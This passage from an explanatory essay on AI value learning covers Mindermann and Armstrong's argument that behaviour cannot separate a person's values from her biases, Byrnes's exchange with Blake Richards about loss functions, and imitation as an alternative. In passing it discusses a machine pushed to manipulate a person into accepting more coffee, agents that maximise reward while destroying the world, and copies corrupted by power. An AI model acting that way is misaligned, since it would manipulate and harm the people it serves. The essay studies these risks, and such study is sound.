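2. The rational account needs only that program and a few extra instructions, which give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and choose the highest reward. The anti-rational account adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner. The account with no preferences is equally easy to construct.
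3. All three are therefore close to the shortest accounts possible.

The shortest program for her policy might happen to compute her choices from her real desires and cravings. Even then, the other accounts can include that same program to generate her choices and combine the result with different rewards.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, but do not prove, that the reasonable account is considerably longer than these three. A reasonable account has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions. An account that reflects one set of judgements therefore contains information that is not in the policy.

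This claim is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the reasonable account were among the shortest, reversing both its reward and its planner would give an account of almost the same length. Any difference of a few bits would depend on the programming language, not on the person, so a preference for short programs is a poor way to decide whether a machine should give her what she wants or the opposite.

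### Ways to find the reasonable account

Mindermann and Armstrong do not think the problem is hopeless. People judge one another's desires and weaknesses every day and often agree. Since behaviour alone cannot produce this agreement, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to fail. The paper calls these normative assumptions. An engineer could build some of them into the learner, such as the assumption that people usually get what they want in easy, familiar situations, or that a person's regret about a choice is better evidence of their values than the choice itself. The second assumption would favour the "tempted" account if the coffee drinker often complained about lying awake.

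Researchers have already done this for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, by inferring the bias and the preferences together. These methods depend on the right assumptions. A machine with a wrong model of how people fail can become confident in the wrong reward, and more data of the same kind may only make it more confident.

The theorem covers only what a person does in each situation, but a complete recording would also include the brain activity between the situation and the action. If Byrnes is right that innate circuits send reward signals to the parts of the brain that learn, the split between planner and reward has a physical counterpart. A signal that makes an action more likely in future could count as positive reward, which would rule out the anti-rational account. The account with no preferences would also look wrong if the recording showed her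 weighing up the two drinks.

This is a strong reply to the theorem as it stands, but a reward signal in the brain differs from what a person values. The craving for coffee at night probably involves reward signals too. Evolution shaped those signals, and, as Mindermann and Armstrong point out, human goals differ from evolution's. Someone still has to decide whether her craving or her regret has more authority. Under Christiano's definition, a simulated copy of the person makes that decision.

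### Whether any loss function would stay aligned

Engineers could also look directly for a loss function that produces a well-behaved machine, without extracting anyone's values. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, said in a podcast interview that he worried less about AI becoming a source of evil than about people using it for bad purposes. He expected AI to "always reflect our own evils to us".

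Byrnes disagreed in *Response to Blake Richards*. He and Richards both think that the cortex learns by reducing losses, but Byrnes argued that a machine with the same learning algorithm would have human inclinations, such as friendship or laziness, only if it also had human-like losses. The program AlphaZero, for example, learns to win at chess, but it would learn to lose on purpose if it were rewarded for losing. Byrnes wrote that nobody knows which losses would make a brain-like machine try to bring about a good future, or even which would ensure that it did not try to exterminate humanity.

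A reader of the post went further and claimed that probably no well-defined loss function "would remain aligned under infinite optimization pressure". The reader claimed to be able to design, for any specified reward, an agent that earned a great deal of it and destroyed the world, and concluded that a system's architecture matters more than its loss. Byrnes preferred "maybe" to "probably" and called this an important open question. He agreed that a reward alone does not determine what an agent will do, but he was asking only about brain-like learners.

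His main evidence was that almost no humans want to exterminate humanity. He doubted that a much cleverer person with the same upbringing and social instincts would reliably come to want it, though he said he did not know. This is a reasonable ground for hope, but nobody has observed such a person. Byrnes considered human social instincts only a possible starting point, and said the humans he had met were not very reassuring.

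The reader's claim matters most if the machine pursues its own loss or reward as a goal. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* argues that it need not. On this view, a loss function is a tool for shaping a system during training, so it doesn't have to capture exactly what people want or be safe for a clever agent to pursue. A comment on *Four usages of loss in AI* similarly objects to calling a loss "aligned", and recommends saying how the trained system should think and why a given loss would make it think that way. This weakens the demand for a perfect loss but makes the system's inductive bias more important, because we can no longer infer the system's goals from the loss alone.

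### What imitation would copy

Imitating a person doesn't require separating her values from her biases. A machine that imitates the coffee drinker chooses tea at lunch and coffee at night, as she does, and its designers don't have to decide whether the coffee is a mistake.

Strong optimisation also affects imitation and reward maximisation differently. If a machine is rewarded for each cup of coffee she accepts, more optimisation pushes it to find ways to make her accept more. If it instead minimises log loss on her choices, it gains nothing by exceeding her own rate of 70%. The best possible imitator is therefore no more extreme than the person in the recorded situations, but its behaviour in other situations depends on what it learned and how it generalises.

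A faithful imitator also copies faults. If the person it imitates forgets to carry a digit, pays too much for chocolate after thinking of a large number, or lies, it will do the same. An imitator of many people will reproduce some cruelty and prejudice. Richards's remark that AI reflects human evils describes such a machine well, even if Byrnes is right that it doesn't apply to every machine.

An imitator also cannot do better than the person it imitates at any single step, which is one reason researchers try to infer rewards instead. Engineers could run many copies of the imitator, or run it faster than a brain. *Response to Blake Richards* suggests machines might eventually think a hundred times faster than people. But the copies, like Christiano's virtual human, would be in a situation no recording covers, and power might corrupt them as it sometimes corrupts people.

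Still, a good imitator could help with alignment in ways that a guessed reward could not. People could ask it to explain its goals and the reasons for them, and it could correct them when they misunderstood. It would fail in ways that people already know how to anticipate. It could also supply the normative assumptions that nobody has managed to write down. A model trained on a whole community would learn to predict the pupil's answer of 28 and the teacher's correction, or the late coffee and the friend's advice against it. Engineers could then use the predicted corrections and advice to judge the predicted behavior. They would have to decide whose corrections to trust, since teachers make mistakes and friends give bad advice.
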